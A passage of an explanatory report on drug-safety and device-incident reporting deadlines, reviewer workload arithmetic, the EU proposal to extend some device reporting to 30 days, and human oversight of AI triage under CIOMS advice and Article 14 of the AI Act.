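An internal deadline gives a company time to catch a stalled case, but only if someone checks for overdue cases. Novo Nordisk had such a deadline, and one case still waited seven weeks. The daily review the company later promised would have shown that case as overdue four days before the legal deadline, leaving enough time to review and send it.

The gap between an internal limit and the legal deadline matters because reviewers in a surge miss a one-day limit long before any report is legally late. If managers treat each miss as a failure, they put reviewers under time pressure that the law does not require. An internal limit is more useful as a signal that reviewers need help. It should also run from the date of each case, to avoid a rush at the end of the month.

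Reviewers can also reduce the pressure by sending an incomplete report on time and following up later, which the law already allows. Suppose that during the surge the reviewer takes three minutes to confirm that a case is reportable and send a first report, then eight minutes for the full review when she has time. This takes one minute more per case than a single ten-minute review. The first reports take 180 minutes a day and leave 240 for full reviews, enough for 30 cases. After 30 days, she has 900 full reviews outstanding, which would take about 17 working days, but she has sent every first report promptly.

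This arrangement is safe only if the reviewer can decide to report a case after the three-minute look, but never to reject one. If she can also confirm "non-serious" or "invalid" in that time, the most dangerous decisions get the shortest review and nobody returns to them. A first report that nobody completes is of little use to the regulator, so the company needs a list of old follow-ups as well as old cases.

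### Giving device makers 30 days

In December 2025, the European Commission proposed giving medical device manufacturers 30 days instead of 15 to report some serious incidents. According to Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025), the change covers "non-critical" serious incidents, so it would not lengthen the 10-day limit for deaths or the 2-day limit for serious public health threats.

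The change is part of a much larger revision of the device rules. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) argues that several current requirements are out of proportion to the devices' risks and may lead manufacturers to withdraw products. Small and medium-sized companies, which make up about 90% of the industry, are the least likely to have spare reviewers. The law firm Arthur Cox's *MDR IVDR overview of the Commission's December 2025 proposed amendments* describes the relaxed reporting rules as a way to ease pressure on both regulators and companies.

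EU countries have broadly supported the reporting changes, though the Council of the European Union's June progress report, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), says that several were cautious about the combined effect of relaxing so many rules. Health ministers approved the Council's negotiating position on December 8, 2026, according to Sigmalive's *Συμβούλιο Υγείας ΕΕ* (2026). In the European Parliament, the health committee has approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The full Parliament was expected to vote in December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). The Parliament and the Council must then agree on a single text, so manufacturers must still meet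 the 15-day deadline.

Queueing arithmetic supports a longer deadline for temporary surges. If more cases arrive each day (A) than a team can review (C), a case that arrives on day t waits t × (A − C) / C days. It will miss a limit of D working days if

t > D × C / (A − C)

The table applies this to the example reviewer, who can finish 42 cases a day. It assumes medical review can use the whole legal period, about 11 working days under the current deadline and 21 under the proposed one.

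| Load | First late case, 15-day deadline | First late case, 30-day deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 60 cases a day for 30 working days | Day 26 | None |
| 60 cases a day for 60 working days | Day 26 | Day 50 |
| 46 cases a day permanently | Day 116 | Day 221 |

The longer deadline gives the reviewer ten extra working days only once, so 420 more cases can wait without being late. If four more cases keep arriving each day than she can review, those 420 places fill up in 105 working days, or about five months. After that, new cases are late again if she takes them in order, and each reaches the regulator about two weeks later than under the old deadline. Only more reviewers, fewer cases or shorter reviews can fix a lasting overload.

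The main argument against the change is that it would delay the regulator's response. Suppose a faulty pump injures one patient a week, and the regulator acts after three reports. If the manufacturer uses all of the extra 15 days, about two more patients are injured before the regulator acts. European law already lets manufacturers meet the 15-day deadline by sending an incomplete first report before they finish investigating. Extra time is also not always spent on review. When the FDA's review deadline for standard drugs changed, the peak in approvals moved with it, and reviewers of device incidents could similarly end up rushing on day 29 instead of day 14.

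Experience in the United States offers little support for the idea that 30 days is enough to prevent late reports. Manufacturers there already have 30 days to file most device reports, and most of the late ones missed the deadline by months.

Nobody seems to have estimated how the European change would affect the quality of reports. The Commission calculated how much money the revision would save but did not carry out a full impact assessment, because it expected the law's main features to stay the same. Public criticism has concentrated on other parts of the revision. *Medizinprodukte*, a statement by TÜV-Verband, the association of German technical inspection companies, warns of safety gaps from fewer independent checks and weaker AI requirements. Some of the association's members earn money from such checks, so its argument should be treated with caution, though it may still be right.

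### CIOMS and Article 14 on human oversight

CIOMS advises matching human oversight to risk but leaves the details to each company. RAPS's *International group proposes best practices for AI* quotes CIOMS's view that oversight should follow "quality assurance principles", and rechecking samples and planting errors both fit these principles well. In the minutes of a June 2025 meeting, CIOMS (2025) adds a third arrangement to the human in the loop and the human on the loop. In this arrangement, called the human in command, a person decides whether, when and how to use the AI.

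Whether people see the AI's result before judging a case themselves affects overreliance more than whether they are in the loop or on the loop. A person on the loop normally sees the result first, which seems to invite the anchoring that did the most harm under time pressure, but the company can hide the result until the person has answered. A person in the loop who starts from the AI's draft has more contact with the case but may be just as anchored.

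CIOMS also expects companies to need fewer safety staff as AI takes over more tasks, according to RAPS. If a company cuts staff in proportion to the work the software saves, utilization stays the same and reviewers gain no time for checking. The company also has fewer trained people to call on in a surge.

Article 14 of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much (which the Act calls automation bias), overrule it and stop it. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the article generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

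Article 14 probably does not cover software that sorts safety cases. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes triaging emergency patients, hiring and credit scoring, but not sorting reports of side effects or device faults. AI in a medical device can also be high-risk, but software that helps a company sort its reports is not normally a medical device, because it does not diagnose or treat anyone. A company could still follow Article 14 voluntarily.

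As adopted, the Act applied Article 14 to the listed uses from August 2, 2026, and to AI in products such as medical devices a year later. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so companies need to check the current text. Article 14 might not apply to medical devices even then, because the revision of the device rules would exempt them from most of the Act's high-risk requirements, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. The Council of the European Union reported that several countries support this to avoid overlapping rules, while some want broader powers to set AI requirements specifically for devices.

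An inspector could check some of these duties much more easily than others:

| Duty or advice | What an inspector can check |
|---|---|
| Send reports on time, under the reporting laws | Dates of receipt and submission |
| Let people overrule the software, under Article 14 where it applies | Whether the function exists and how often people use it |
| Help people stay aware of automation bias, under Article 14 where it applies | Warnings and training records, but not whether people are alert |
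| Match oversight to risk, as CIOMS advises | The written plan, and whether staff followed it |
| Catch the software's mistakes | Results of planted errors and rechecked samples, if the company keeps them |

Training reviewers about automation bias is easy to document but may be one of the weaker remedies. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical studies in which interventions at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about their biases beforehand. Article 14 sets no minimum review time and no share of errors that people must catch. A provider could therefore supply the required warnings and override button, and a reviewer with 60 cases to finish could still approve every label.
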